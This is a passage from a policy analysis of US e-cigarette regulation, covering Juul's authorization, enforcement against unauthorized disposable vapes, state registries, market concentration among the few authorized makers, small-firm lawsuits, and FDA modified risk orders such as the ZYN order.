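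Critics make a similar charge about the authorization. Glantz (2025), in *FDA ignores current science to give Juul a pass*, points to Trump's campaign promise on vaping and complains that the FDA relied mostly on research from before 2020. That criticism of the research is fair for much of the discussion of health effects, though the agency used newer studies of quitting and teenage use. Politics is a weaker explanation, because the FDA had withdrawn the refusal and asked for the missing data under President Biden. The summary, signed on 15 July 2025, gives the dates of most of the final scientific reviews as "TBD". This may be a clerical error, but it makes the last stage harder to reconstruct.

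Others objected to authorizing Juul at all. In a letter published by Senator Durbin's office (2025), members of Congress held the company responsible for addicting millions of children. Richardson (2025), in *FDA’s Authorization of Juul Is a Big Step Backward*, blamed Juul for most of the surge in high school vaping between 2017 and 2019. Under the Tobacco Control Act, however, the FDA must base its decision on the likely future effects of selling a product, and the agency had refused Juul in 2022 on toxicological grounds, not because of the company's past conduct. The authorization also excluded the mango, mint and other sweet flavors that Juul had once sold.

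The company's history is a better reason to check its evidence closely. Juul's largest clinical study, which measured toxic chemicals in smokers' blood and urine after six days, had 340 major departures from the study plan. Inspectors could not verify the main results at two clinics that had enrolled more than half the participants, because the clinics had never received the test data. FDA scientists decided the other evidence was strong enough. Given Juul's record, the agency could reasonably have asked an independent laboratory to repeat the study.

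### Asking for data before refusing

If the FDA had sent a second deficiency letter in June 2022 instead of a refusal, and Juul had replied as quickly as it did in 2024, the agency would have had an answer by September. It could then have refused the products on a much stronger record or authorized them years earlier. The FDA could not have asked all the questions it asked in 2024, because it was still developing its method for adding up cancer risks, but it could have asked Juul where in the application to find the data on the four chemicals.

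Such letters take up reviewers' time, and companies may submit weak applications in the hope that the agency will tell them how to improve. When a product is already on sale, each extra round also means it is sold for longer before the review is finished. An agency can limit these problems by sending one letter that names each missing test and an acceptable method, setting a deadline, and then deciding based on whatever it has received by then.

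Requesting specific missing data before refusing an application works best for laboratory tests, which a company can finish in a few months. It would have helped fewer of the flavored-liquid makers refused in 2021, since most lacked a long-term study. Juul got its second chance by hiring lawyers who could reach a federal court within a day. A rule requiring a specific request before any refusal for missing data would give smaller applicants the same opportunity.

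## Policing products that never received authorization

Juul was based in the United States and had a great deal to lose, so a single FDA order nearly bankrupted it. Many of the companies that took over its younger customers are in China, have never applied for authorization, and can drop a brand name as soon as it attracts attention. By December 2025, unauthorized products made up more than two-thirds of e-cigarette sales in ordinary shops.

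### How disposables took over

The FDA's 2020 policy on flavored cartridges did not cover disposables (CDC Foundation, *Monitoring U.S. E-Cigarette Sales*, 2023). Juul had already stopped selling its sweet flavors, and disposables took their place. Monthly sales of disposables grew from 4.1 million units in February 2020 to 12.3 million in June 2024 (CDC Foundation, 2024). By March 2026 they had fallen to 10.6 million, still more than half of all e-cigarette units sold, according to NAQC, an association of telephone services that help people quit tobacco.

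Disposables also grew larger, cheaper and stronger between 2020 and 2024, and the total amount of nicotine sold in e-cigarettes rose by 249 percent, according to Truth Initiative's *The majority of e-cigarettes on the market are illegal*. Most disposables come from Shenzhen, a Chinese manufacturing center where factories can copy a popular design quickly and cheaply. A maker that ignores the FDA also saves the cost of an application.

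Elf Bar, a Shenzhen brand, was the most popular e-cigarette among underage users in 2023, according to Perrone's *FDA and DOJ pledge more cooperation on illegal e-cigarettes*. It later appeared in American shops as EB Design. Renaming a product costs the maker little more than new packaging, but officials who have built a case around the old name have to document the new product as well.

### How much of the market is illegal

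The best recent estimate, from Schoute, Kittle and colleagues (2026) in *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025*, is that unauthorized products made up 69.4 percent of e-cigarette sales by value. They checked each product in checkout-scanner records against the FDA's list of authorized products. The records came from the market research company Circana, which projects national sales from a large sample of shops.

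| Category | Share of all sales | Unauthorized share within the category |
|---|---|---|
| Disposables | 41.7% | 97.6% |
| Refill pods and cartridges | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| Tobacco flavor | 20.8% | 6.9% |
| Menthol flavor | 38.6% | 73.9% |
| All other flavors | 38.8% | 100% |

The records cover convenience stores, supermarkets, drugstores, gas stations and military bases, but not vape shops, tobacco specialists or websites. Vape shops and websites are known to sell unauthorized products, so the illegal share of the whole market is probably higher. Matching the records to authorized products is also imprecise, because a maker can change an authorized product's label without telling the public. Schoute and colleagues counted 30 products as authorized based on probable matches. If all those matches were wrong, the illegal share would be 77.5 percent.

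Unauthorized refills accounted for about 28 of the 69 percentage points, although public discussion focuses mostly on disposables. Unauthorized menthol products had almost exactly the same share, which suggests the two groups largely overlap. Much of the illegal market in ordinary shops is therefore probably menthol pods, not fruit-flavored disposables.

Other published estimates are higher. Burr wrote in December 2026 that 86 percent of American e-cigarettes were illicit. That matches an earlier Truth Initiative estimate, made when the FDA had authorized only 34 products, none of them Juul's. Juul held 17.8 percent of the market in 2024, so its authorization in 2025 could by itself explain nearly all the difference between 86 and 69 percent. If so, the illegal share fell because the FDA legalized pods already on the shelves, not because illegal products left the market.

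Perrone reported in May 2026 that, by some estimates, disposable Chinese vapes made up 80 percent of US sales. Disposables of every kind made up only 41.7 percent of sales in the shops that Circana tracks. Even if untracked sellers sold only Chinese disposables, they would need almost twice the revenue of the tracked shops for the 80 percent estimate to be right. That is possible but seems unlikely.

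Estimates in dollars vary even more. Circana's preliminary data put sales of flavored disposables at $2.4 billion in 2024, down 25 percent from 2023, according to Profit's *Illegal U.S. vape sales worth at least $2.4 billion in 2024* (2025). Altria estimated that the whole vape market grew by 30 percent in the same year, "driven entirely by illicit products". Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird put annual sales of illegal Chinese vapes at more than $11 billion in her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Releases Statement on Vape Registry Win* (2026). Sales may have moved from convenience stores to vape shops, which would explain some of the differences. But Altria is losing customers to illegal products and Bird was defending a law against them, so both had reason to favor a high estimate.

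### Warning letters and fines

The FDA usually starts with a warning letter. The company has 15 working days to explain how it will correct the violation, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Warns Retailers for Illegal Sales*. The letter carries no penalty, and the FDA generally takes stronger action only if it finds another violation later. The FDA's *Tobacco Regulation Activities*, its report to Congress for the year to September 2025, gives these figures:

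| Action in the year to September 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Warning letters to shops over unauthorized products | about 120 |
| Warning letters to online retailers | over 75 |
| Warning letters to manufacturers | over 125 |
| Complaints seeking fines from shops over unauthorized products | 20 |
| Complaints seeking fines from online retailers | over 40 |
| Complaints seeking fines from manufacturers | 14 |
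| Products refused at the border | over 9,000 |
| Lawsuits seeking injunctions | 12 |
| Seizure operations at distributors and shops | 13 |
| Large seizure operations at ports | 2 |

The FDA does far more to stop sales to minors than to stop sales of unauthorized products. In the same year, it inspected about 119,000 tobacco shops, sent 11,600 warning letters over underage sales and sought 3,400 fines for them. Many of those shops probably had unauthorized vapes on display. Underage sales are easier to prove because an inspector only has to watch a young buyer make a purchase, whereas checking a shelf requires identifying each device and looking up its status. Even so, with only 20 fines that year over unauthorized products, shopkeepers had little reason to worry about being fined for selling them.

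The fines are also small. The FDA sought just over $21,000 from each of the roughly 60 retailers, or about $1.3 million in total. The basic maximum was $15,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation, but the law allows penalties for intentional violations of up to $250,000 per 30-day period and $10 million in total.

### The jury ruling in Texas

Even a small fine can take years to impose. Texas Tobacco Barn, the Lubbock shop, kept selling a liquid called Barn Brewed Beetle Juice after the FDA refused to authorize it. The shop promised to stop, but an inspector found the liquid on sale in May 2023. Three months later the FDA sought a fine of $19,192. An administrative judge inside the health department imposed the fine, and the department's appeals board upheld it.

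On 30 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit canceled the fine because the shop had not received a jury trial. The Seventh Amendment guarantees juries in many civil cases, and the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that it covered fines for securities fraud. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan reasoned that the Texas fine was also meant to punish, and that selling an unauthorized liquid resembled old offenses such as selling tainted wine or deceiving customers about what they were buying. The government conceded that the amendment was relevant but relied on an exception for "public rights", matters such as immigration and tariffs that Congress may leave to agencies. Duncan found no historical basis for extending it to public-health fines.

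Judge Dana Douglas dissented. She wrote that the FDA had accused the shop of selling without permission, an offense unknown to the old English courts, and not of selling a tainted liquid or lying about its contents. Her account fits approval regulation better, because selling a harmless product without authorization would break the law in the same way. Duncan's answer has support in *Jarkesy*, where the Supreme Court treated the type of penalty as more important than the type of offense.

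The ruling doesn't affect the FDA's warning letters, seizures or injunctions, but it threatens its fines. As Duncan describes the law, the FDA seeks fines inside the health department, where there are no juries, so Congress may have to create a way to seek them in court. In another 2026 case, the Supreme Court accepted fines by the communications regulator because a company that refused to pay could get a completely new trial, and Congress could offer vape sellers the same. Until Congress acts, the ruling could affect companies well beyond Texas, because a company may challenge a fine in any circuit where it does business. For example, an online retailer in another state could try to use the decision if it has customers in Texas.

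### Import alerts and border seizures

An import alert lets officials refuse listed products without examining every shipment. After the FDA simplified its procedures for two alerts, refusals rose from 100 products in the 2023 fiscal year to 1,600 in 2024 and more than 9,000 in 2025. In 2025, the FDA and customs officers also seized over 6.5 million e-cigarettes in two large port operations. The larger operation, in Chicago, accounted for 4.7 million of them, worth an estimated $86.5 million.

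An alert's effectiveness depends on accurate shipping documents. In the smaller operation, many shipments had vague descriptions and incorrect values, apparently so that importers could avoid duties and safety checks, CSP Daily News reported. Companies also send refused packages through other ports, according to the Washington Examiner's *As illicit vapes flood the country, authorities ramp up enforcement*. The FDA has written to more than 60 importers and brokers that it suspected of misdeclaring or hiding tobacco products. According to HHS (2025), the FDA warned them that false statements to the government are a federal crime and asked for answers within 30 days. Some recipients corrected their practices or left the trade, though the FDA does not say how many.

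### Injunctions, raids and prosecutions

To get an injunction, the FDA needs the Justice Department to bring a case in federal court. A company that defies the injunction risks punishment for contempt, which makes it much stronger than a warning letter. But an injunction binds only the companies in the case, so it doesn't stop others from selling the same device.

The Justice Department took 88 enforcement actions over e-cigarettes in the four fiscal years to September 2025, according to GAO's *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026). Fifty put an online seller on a list of businesses that had failed to register or had broken other rules on remote sales. The Postal Service may then refuse the seller's packages. Another 20 were legal orders to stop violations, according to HealthDay's *Crackdown on Vapes Falling Short, Report Finds* (2026).

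Gas stations and vape shops sell most illegal vapes over the counter, so a list of online sellers misses most of the trade. Justice Department officials told GAO that they had not needed to assess their resources for this work because they had so few cases. That reasoning is circular, because a department that assigns few people to a problem will bring few cases about it. The department also waits for the FDA to refer cases, and actions increased sharply in 2025 mainly because states began reporting sellers, according to GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026).

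In June 2024 the FDA and the Justice Department set up a task force with the Postal Service and other agencies, two days before a Senate hearing on the lack of enforcement. The task force paused in early 2025, when the administration changed, and later resumed. In February 2025 the attorney general told the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to move resources from tobacco to other priorities.

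The largest domestic action came that September. Federal agents and lawyers moved against five distributors and nine retailers in six states, and took more than 600,000 devices from one warehouse near Chicago, according to Mayer Brown's *DOJ and FDA Increase Enforcement on Unauthorized Vape Sales* (2025). GAO puts the total at more than two million devices in seven states. Some experts consider distributors the best target because raiding one cuts off many shops at once, but a distributor that stays in business can order more stock.

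Criminal cases are the rarest, with one prosecution in GAO's four-year tally. The FDA says its criminal investigators' work led to arrests in fiscal year 2025 but doesn't say how many.

Lack of money does not fully explain this record. The FDA committed about $144 million to tobacco compliance and enforcement in fiscal year 2025 and ended the year with $374 million in unspent user fees, largely because of a cost-cutting drive at the health department. Late that year, Congress directed the use of $200 million in fees, hoping to spur enforcement, according to Tobacco Reporter's *The FDA’s evolving approach to youth-risk mitigation*.

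### Units seized and units sold

The two port operations and the September raids removed about 8.5 million devices in the 2025 fiscal year. A seizure of three million that GAO dates to October 2024 brings the total to 11.5 million. At the March 2026 rate of 10.6 million a month, tracked shops sell about 127 million disposables a year, nearly all of them illegal. The share of the supply that officials intercepted is the number seized divided by the number seized plus the number sold.

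| Assumed annual sales | If officials seized 8.5 million | If officials seized 11.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 127 million (tracked shops only) | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| 254 million (untracked sellers match them) | 3.2% | 4.3% |

The true share could be even lower. Steven Xu, who studies e-cigarettes at the University of Waterloo, estimated that the three million devices equaled 4 percent of one month's Chinese e-cigarette exports to the United States, HealthDay reported. At that rate, 8.5 million devices would be about 1 percent of a year's exports. Those exports may include authorized products, however.

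Losses on this scale barely raise a smuggler's costs. At a hypothetical cost of $3 to make and ship a disposable, losing 6.3 percent of them adds about 20 cents to the cost of each one that gets through. A sustained effort might do more. Federal authorities seized 7.2 million units in September 2025, according to the Washington Examiner. Seizing that many every month would intercept about 40 percent of the supply to tracked shops.

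### State registries

Some states now publish a list of permitted vapes and ban shops from selling anything else, instead of waiting for the FDA to act. An inspector then only has to check a shop's products against the list.

North Carolina passed a law in 2024 that bars the sale of e-cigarettes not on a state list. To list a product, its maker must certify that the FDA has authorized it, or that it was on sale by 8 August 2016 and an application for it was filed with the FDA by 9 September 2020. Superficial changes, such as a new name, do not disqualify a product. The maker pays $2,000 initially and $500 a year thereafter. The state can fine sellers of unlisted products and seize their stock, and competitors can sue them, according to the opinion in *Vapor Technology Association v. Wooten*, available on FindLaw.

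These criteria do not match the FDA's enforcement policy of May 2026, which spares only products with applications from November 2021 or later. A product with a pending 2020 application could therefore be legal to sell under North Carolina's law but a federal enforcement priority, while the reverse could be true of a newer product. The North Carolina General Assembly's *2026 Appropriations Act* (2026) widened, from 1 July 2026, the range of products allowed on the state's list.

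A trade group, a manufacturer, two retailers and a vape user asked the courts to block North Carolina's law. They argued that federal law overrode it because only the federal government may enforce the FDA's approval requirement. On 30 July 2026 the Fourth Circuit refused. The Tobacco Control Act bars states from setting their own premarket review requirements but lets them regulate sales. Judge Stephanie Thacker reasoned that the state need only prove that a product was missing from its list, not that the seller had broken federal law. A maker that had FDA authorization but failed to pay the state's fee would break only the state law.

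The distinction is rather thin, since FDA authorization is the main way onto the list, but it follows the wording of the Act. The court also rejected the argument that the law would defeat Congress's aims by driving vapers back to cigarettes. The decision concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the lawsuit can continue. On the same day, the Eighth Circuit lifted an injunction against Iowa's registry law in an opinion by Grasz (2026). In March, the Fourth Circuit had left Virginia free to enforce the fines under its registry, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Won’t Rehear Order Staying Virginia Vape Registry Injunction* (2026).

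There is little evidence on what registries achieve. One North Carolina retailer said under oath that 58 percent of its 2024 revenue came from products the law would ban, and another predicted that two of its three shops would close. Both companies were trying to block the law, and their statements show how much trade it could affect but not how customers would respond. NAQC reports that fruit, candy and similar flavors have a larger market share in states without statewide flavor policies. State rules may well have caused that difference, but the data leave out vape shops and websites, where some of the sales may have gone.

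### Too little enforcement or too little legal supply

Those who blame weak enforcement can point to the 20 fines against shops and the single prosecution. They also have some evidence that enforcement reduces sales. After the FDA acted against the disposable brand Esco Bars in 2023, the brand's weekly sales fell to about a third of the level predicted from sales of comparable products. But customers may have switched to another illegal brand, so the drop does not prove that enforcement would shrink the whole market.

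Burr says slow authorization leaves smokers to choose between cigarettes and the black market. The sales data partly support him. In December 2025, the only authorized e-cigarettes were tobacco- or menthol-flavored, yet other flavors made up 38.8 percent of sales in tracked shops. Buyers of tobacco-flavored products had plenty of legal choices, and 93 percent of sales in that category were legal. Menthol fits his argument less well, because nearly three-quarters of menthol sales were illegal even though authorized menthol products were available.

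Both explanations are probably right in part, and each remedy depends on the other. If the FDA authorized many more flavors but left illegal sellers alone, companies that had paid for studies would still face cheaper competitors that had not. If it cracked down without expanding the legal supply, more customers would have a reason to seek out smugglers, and some would return to cigarettes.

Researchers could use registries to test the two explanations, because a registry law changes enforcement in one state while the range of federally authorized products stays the same. They could compare that state with similar ones before and after the law took effect, using surveys of what people bought and where, since scanner data would miss a move to websites or vape shops. If most users switched to authorized products or quit, weak enforcement was the main problem. If they bought illegal vapes elsewhere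 or went back to smoking, the legal supply was too narrow.

The reverse test would examine the effect of new authorizations, such as Glas's fruit pods, in places where enforcement had not changed. If illegal fruit-flavored sales fell as legal ones grew, that would support Burr. Researchers would also have to track cigarette sales and teenage vaping because reform, as R Street Institute's *Making It Easier to Leave Cigarettes Behind* argues, should help adults stop smoking without making it easier for young people to start.

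## Who obtains authorization and who is shut out

Five companies hold all U.S. e-cigarette authorizations. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) listed 45 authorized products, counting each device, pod and cartridge separately. It added three JUUL2 products in August, bringing the total to 48, and the FDA's *CTP Newsroom* showed no further e-cigarette authorizations by late November.

| Company | Products, May 2026 | Products, August 2026 | Ties to cigarette makers |
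|---|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds Vapor (Vuse) | 16 | 16 | Belongs to Reynolds American, maker of Camel and Newport |
| NJOY | 10 | 10 | Altria, maker of Marlboro, bought it in 2023 |
| Logic | 8 | 8 | Japan Tobacco bought it in 2015 |
| Juul Labs | 5 | 8 | None now; Altria held 35 percent from 2018 to 2023 |
| Glas | 6 | 6 | None |

Subsidiaries of cigarette companies hold authorizations for 34 of the 48 products, or 71 percent, and their share used to be higher. When the FDA authorized Juul's original products in July 2025, Juul said it was the only authorized maker that did not also make cigarettes, according to Dailyfly's *FDA Authorizes Marketing of Select JUUL Products Following Scientific Review*. Glas later became another. Shoppers have less choice than the number of products suggests. In May 2026 they could buy only six authorized vapes and their refills, according to Vaping360's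 *Updated List of FDA-Authorized Vapes* (2026).

### Fixed costs and long product lists

A study costs about the same however much its sponsor sells. If a study costs $3 million, a company that expects to sell 10 million pods can recover the money by adding 30 cents to the price of each pod, while a shop that expects to sell 20,000 bottles would have to add $150 to the price of each bottle.

Each additional flavor makes the problem worse, because each one has to meet the comparative-efficacy standard. The large companies sell a few pods in two or three flavors, while a small liquid maker's main selling point is variety. NicQuid, the e-liquid maker that won in the Fifth Circuit in August, had applied to sell flavors that included Strawberry-Peach, Spearmint and Menthol Blend. Its evidence on switching came from surveys that questioned people only once. According to the Fifth Circuit, the FDA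 objected that the surveys neither covered the products in the application nor compared flavors.

### Why the cost estimates differ

In 2016 the FDA estimated that an application for an e-liquid would cost between $181,686 and $2,014,120, according to a Fifth Circuit opinion in *Kealani Distribution, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (Summerhays, 2026). An expert witness for a nicotine pouch company has since put the cost of a PMTA at $3 million to $13 million (Regulatory Oversight, *Federal Court Finds FDA Likely Failed to Assess Economic Impact*, 2026).

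Most of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about clinical trials. The FDA said in 2016 that it did not expect applications to include randomized trials, while the expert reported knowing of no application the agency had accepted without one. The two estimates also cover different products, and the expert was testifying for a company that wanted to show the burden was heavy. But the FDA's figure is clearly too low for a flavored e-cigarette today, because it leaves out randomized trials, which the agency now prefers.

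A third figure, about $2,000 a year, comes from the FDA's analysis of its 2021 rule on the contents of applications. It covers only the cost that rule added for most small businesses. The FDA attributed the cost of the studies themselves to the 2016 deeming rule.

A shop with a long product list cannot afford to apply for every product, even at the lowest estimate. At $181,686 for each of its more than 2,200 liquids, Texas Tobacco Barn would have spent about $400 million, though it could have saved a great deal by testing similar liquids together. In upholding the 2021 rule, Summerhays also noted that applicants may use published research. Such research helps with toxicology, where two liquids may share most of their ingredients. It has done little for flavored products, because hardly any published study compares a small company's mango liquid with its tobacco one.

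### What an authorization is worth

NJOY was an independent company when it won its first authorizations, for tobacco-flavored products, in 2022. In March 2023, Altria agreed to buy it for $2.75 billion. Altria also agreed to pay the sellers another $250 million if the FDA authorized the 5 percent menthol pod for the NJOY Ace, according to Vaping360's *FDA Authorizes First Menthol Vapes*. The FDA authorized the pod in June 2024.

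The main price is weak evidence of what an authorization is worth, because Altria was also buying a brand, a staff and a working business. The extra payment is much better evidence because it depended on a single FDA decision. It was about 19 times the expert's highest estimate for the cost of an application. A company that expected to gain $250 million from authorization would find a $13 million application worthwhile even with a one-in-ten chance of success.

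Few small companies could earn that much from the same pod, because they lack Altria's access to shops nationwide. An independent maker with a promising application may therefore do best by selling itself to a cigarette company. In this way, the largest firms can end up with the authorizations even if the FDA treats every applicant alike.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

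By number of products, the five companies' shares in May 2026 were 35.6, 22.2, 17.8, 13.3 and 11.1 percent, which gives an index of 2,375. The JUUL2 authorizations lowered it to 2,257. The measure is crude because an old cartridge that hardly anyone buys counts as much as a best-selling pod.

An index based on sales requires some assumptions. Authorized products made up 30.6 percent of sales in tracked shops in December 2025, and Juul had 17.8 percent of the market in 2024. Suppose that Juul kept that share, Reynolds made the remaining 12.8 points of authorized sales, and each unauthorized brand had 1 percent of sales.

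| What the index covers | Index |
|---|---|
| Authorized products, by number (May 2026) | 2,375 |
| Authorized products, by assumed sales | 5,134 |
| All products, by assumed sales | 550 |
| All products, if Reynolds also made every unauthorized pod and cartridge | 2,055 |

Dividing the 12.8 points equally among Reynolds, NJOY and Logic would lower the second figure to about 4,000, which is still very high. The authorized and total figures differ so much because excluding illegal products raises Juul's share from 17.8 to 58 percent, even though its sales are the same.

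The last row is an extreme case, but it matters because large companies can sell unauthorized products too. In October 2023, the FDA refused to authorize Reynolds's menthol and mixed-berry pods for the Vuse Alto, according to its *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders*. Unauthorized refills made up about 28 percent of all sales in December 2025, and some may well have been Vuse. Perrone (2026) reports in *Juul gets OK to sell updated vaping device with age-gating technology* that Vuse now outsells Juul.

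The index for all products better describes the market a gas station customer faces, because illegal brands compete on price and flavor. The index for authorized products shows where the market would head if the FDA removed the illegal ones and authorized nothing new. Customers would then depend on a few companies, most of which also sell cigarettes and may not want smokers to switch too quickly.

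### The small companies' lawsuits

Small companies have used the Regulatory Flexibility Act, a 1980 law on how federal rules affect small businesses, to challenge the burden. The act requires an agency either to analyze those effects and consider alternatives, or to certify, with reasons, that the rule will not have a significant effect on a substantial number of small businesses. The FDA certified its 2021 rule.

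Seven e-liquid makers and a trade association argued that the certification had no factual basis, but lost in the Fifth Circuit on 26 February 2026. Summerhays, a trial judge sitting with the appeals court, found that the FDA had already estimated the cost of e-liquid applications in 2016. The agency had openly predicted then that compliance costs would drive many companies out of business and lead to "significant market consolidation". He added that Congress itself had required applicants to report everything they knew about health risks, so the agency could not excuse small companies from doing so.

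Zest Brands, which makes ZEO nicotine pouches, did better in Florida. It had applied in 2022 to sell its synthetic nicotine pouches, but on 30 January 2026 the FDA refused to file the applications, which ended the review before any scientist had assessed the product. In an order made public in June, a federal judge suspended that refusal until the case ends. The judge called the FDA's certification “facially false”. The agency had said that its 2016 analysis covered the costs, but in that analysis it had said it was “unable to quantify the costs” for new products other than e-cigarettes and e-liquids. It also had not considered synthetic nicotine, which the law did not yet cover.

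The two rulings are compatible, because the FDA had estimated costs for e-liquids but not for pouches. The Florida order applies only to Zest and its distributor. It does not authorize the pouches, which remain illegal to sell. According to Regulatory Oversight, though, the FDA is now less likely to act against them. The FDA has appealed. Another pouch maker has brought a similar claim in Washington, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Enorama Sues FDA for Disparate Pouch PMTAs*.

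Even a final victory might not help small companies much, because the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires an agency to study the burden on them and explain its choices, but not to reduce that burden. The FDA could publish a proper analysis, conclude that many small pouch makers will close, and keep the same requirements. The analysis would still be useful because it would force the agency to state what an application actually costs.

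### Who gains from the 2026 guidance

Protection under the May 2026 guidance depends on an application reaching scientific review. Brian King, the former head of the FDA's tobacco center, told Perrone that few applications get that far, because they need detailed health data on smokers who switch. He said the policy was “certainly going to benefit the larger tobacco companies”. King now works for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which is suing to overturn the guidance, but his point about the cost of the data is consistent with the record.

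Tony Abboud of the Vapor Technology Association, which represents smaller companies, said that big companies would love "to see their largest swath of competitors out of the marketplace". Lobbyists for small firms were less certain than King about the result and told Perrone it was too early to judge. At least one liquid maker expects to gain, since the company behind Naked 100 has asked to defend the guidance in court. The policy probably favors companies that could afford a serious application, whether or not they make cigarettes.

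The companies with the most to lose are small American firms that have registered with the FDA and obey its orders. Foreign manufacturers do not have to register, a gap the agency proposed to close in June 2026, and many have sold their products without applying for authorization.

### Did the industry capture the regulator?

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Companies might use political influence to win favorable decisions. They might also support expensive requirements because their smaller rivals cannot afford them.

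There is plenty of evidence that companies have tried to gain influence. Reynolds and Altria have given millions of dollars to political committees supporting President Trump and to causes such as his inauguration and planned White House ballroom. Vaping companies appealed to him for months before the FDA authorized the first fruit-flavored pods. Commissioner Makary resigned after months of complaints from industry lobbyists close to the White House. Years earlier, Altria had drafted a bill to exempt existing e-cigarettes from review.

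But political pressure does not fit the timing of the e-cigarette authorizations. The FDA issued all 34 of the cigarette companies' e-cigarette authorizations between October 2021 and July 2024, under President Biden. Since Trump returned to office, every new e-cigarette authorization has gone to Juul or Glas. The cigarette companies have done better with nicotine pouches. For example, the FDA authorized 24 of Reynolds's Velo products in October 2026. Political pressure is a more plausible explanation for the 2026 guidance, but it is still unproven.

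The FDA has also refused many products from large companies. It turned down menthol products from Reynolds and Logic, and between 2022 and 2025 it issued five rounds of refusals to Fontem, the Imperial Brands subsidiary that makes blu e-cigarettes. Fontem has no authorized e-cigarettes, even though its parent is one of the world's largest cigarette companies.

Altria's record is some evidence against the theory that large companies wanted high costs. In 2019 it asked the FDA to find simpler formats that would make applications less work, according to Helix Innovations, and it is now suing to overturn the 2021 rule. A company can still benefit from a cost it complains about if the cost hurts its rivals more. Altria says publicly that it wants rigorous review but faster decisions, which would suit a company that can pay for good studies and loses money while it waits.

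Defenders of the FDA can reply that large companies win because they submit better evidence. Juul submitted more than 110 studies, while NicQuid relied on surveys. This explains the decisions without corruption, but the complaint about cost still stands, because companies pay for much of that evidence. Glas shows that a small company can succeed, but the FDA authorized its fruit pods because of their age lock, and the company waited about five years for that decision.

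The FDA's reviews did not create Juul's dominance, because Juul was already dominant before the agency authorized its first e-cigarette in 2021. But the law may have helped protect that dominance. From August 2016, the deeming rule barred new products that lacked authorization, so Juul, which was already on sale, faced no lawful newcomers.

The FDA could reduce the large companies' advantage without accepting weaker evidence. It could pay for trials of common flavors in standard refillable devices and let any maker use the results if the maker tested its own liquid for toxicity. As of September 2025, the agency had $374 million in unspent user fees, which would cover 28 applications at the expert's highest cost estimate. Makers of sealed pods would gain less from such trials, because how well a pod satisfies a smoker depends partly on the device.

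## Approving claims that a product is less harmful

The FDA authorized Vuse, Juul and other e-cigarettes partly because they expose users to far fewer toxic chemicals than cigarettes do. But their makers may not say so in advertisements. The PMTA gets a tobacco product onto the market, but a company needs a second permission, a modified risk order, before it can sell the product as less harmful, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA Authorizes Modified Risk Claims for ZYN Nicotine Pouches*.

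### What counts as a claim

Under the U.S. Code's *Modified risk tobacco products*, a product needs an FDA order if its label or advertising suggests, even implicitly, that it carries less risk than another tobacco product, exposes users to less of a substance, or is free of one. An order is also needed if the label or advertising uses the words "light", "mild" or "low", or if the maker does anything else through the media that would lead consumers to believe the product is safer, which could include giving an interview.

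When the FDA allowed a risk claim for ZYN nicotine pouches, it warned the maker, Swedish Match, that describing them as an aid to stopping smoking would take them out of the modified risk category, because drug law covers such claims. Swedish Match may therefore say that using ZYN instead of cigarettes is less risky, but not that ZYN helps smokers give up cigarettes, even though the product's public-health benefit depends on their doing so.

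### Risk orders and exposure orders

The Act provides two kinds of order. For one kind, a risk order, the applicant must show that the product, “as it is actually used by consumers”, will significantly reduce harm to individual users and will benefit the health of the whole population. This is stricter than the public-health standard that a product must meet to be sold. The FDA must consider whether people who would otherwise have quit tobacco will switch to the product, whether non-users will start using it, and how the product compares with approved medicines for quitting. Actual use matters because a "light" cigarette may yield less tar in a machine test while the smoker inhales more deeply to make up for it.

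If only long-term studies of disease could prove that a product reduces risk, the company can seek an exposure order instead. The order lets the company say only that the product contains or delivers less of a substance, or none. The company must show that the substance is harmful, that the reduction is substantial, that users will not take in much more of other harmful substances, and that later studies are reasonably likely to find less disease or fewer deaths. It must also test the wording on consumers to show that the claim will not mislead them into thinking the product is less harmful. The last two requirements are in tension, because the FDA must expect a health benefit, while consumers must read about reduced exposure to harmful chemicals without concluding that a benefit has been demonstrated.

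For either order, the FDA must publish the application, invite comments and refer the application to the Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee. The committee has 60 days to make recommendations, but the FDA makes the decision. The Act sets no deadline for that decision and only requires the agency to set a reasonable timetable. Swedish Match waited 816 days for its ZYN orders. It applied on 5 April 2024, the committee met on 22 January 2026, and the FDA issued the orders on 30 June 2026.

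Exposure orders last at most five years. Risk orders must also have an end date, but the Act does not cap their length. Every company with an order must study how the claim affects the public and report the results each year. The FDA must withdraw an order if the evidence no longer supports it, if the company fails to do the studies, or if the comparison stops being valid, for example because a new product standard has made cigarettes less dangerous.

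FDA's *Modified Risk Granted Orders* (2026), the letter authorizing the ZYN claim, shows what these studies involve. Swedish Match must track how many users switch completely from cigarettes, how many keep smoking, and whether users understand that they have to stop smoking to reduce their risk. It must also monitor use by people under 18 and by those aged 18 to 20. For the first six months, it must send the FDA all its advertisements 30 days before using them. It must keep doing this permanently for television and radio advertisements, though none of the advertisements need the agency's approval. The FDA observed that ZYN's existing marketing, which includes rewards programs and sponsored concerts and sports events, used tactics known to appeal to young people. It recommended changes but did not require them, because the evidence so far suggested that few young people were taking up pouches.

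### The orders granted so far

The FDA's *Modified Risk Granted Orders*, a list of every order with its date, showed five groups of products in August 2026.

| Product | First order | Kind | Subject of the claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Snus | 22 October 2019 | Risk | Six diseases | Renewed to November 2032 |
| IQOS | 7 July 2020 | Exposure | Harmful chemicals | Renewed April 2026 |
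| VLN cigarettes | 23 December 2021 | Exposure | Nicotine | Expires December 2026, renewal under review |
| Copenhagen Classic Snuff | 16 March 2023 | Risk | Lung cancer | Five-year order |
| ZYN | 30 June 2026 | Risk | Six diseases | Five-year order |

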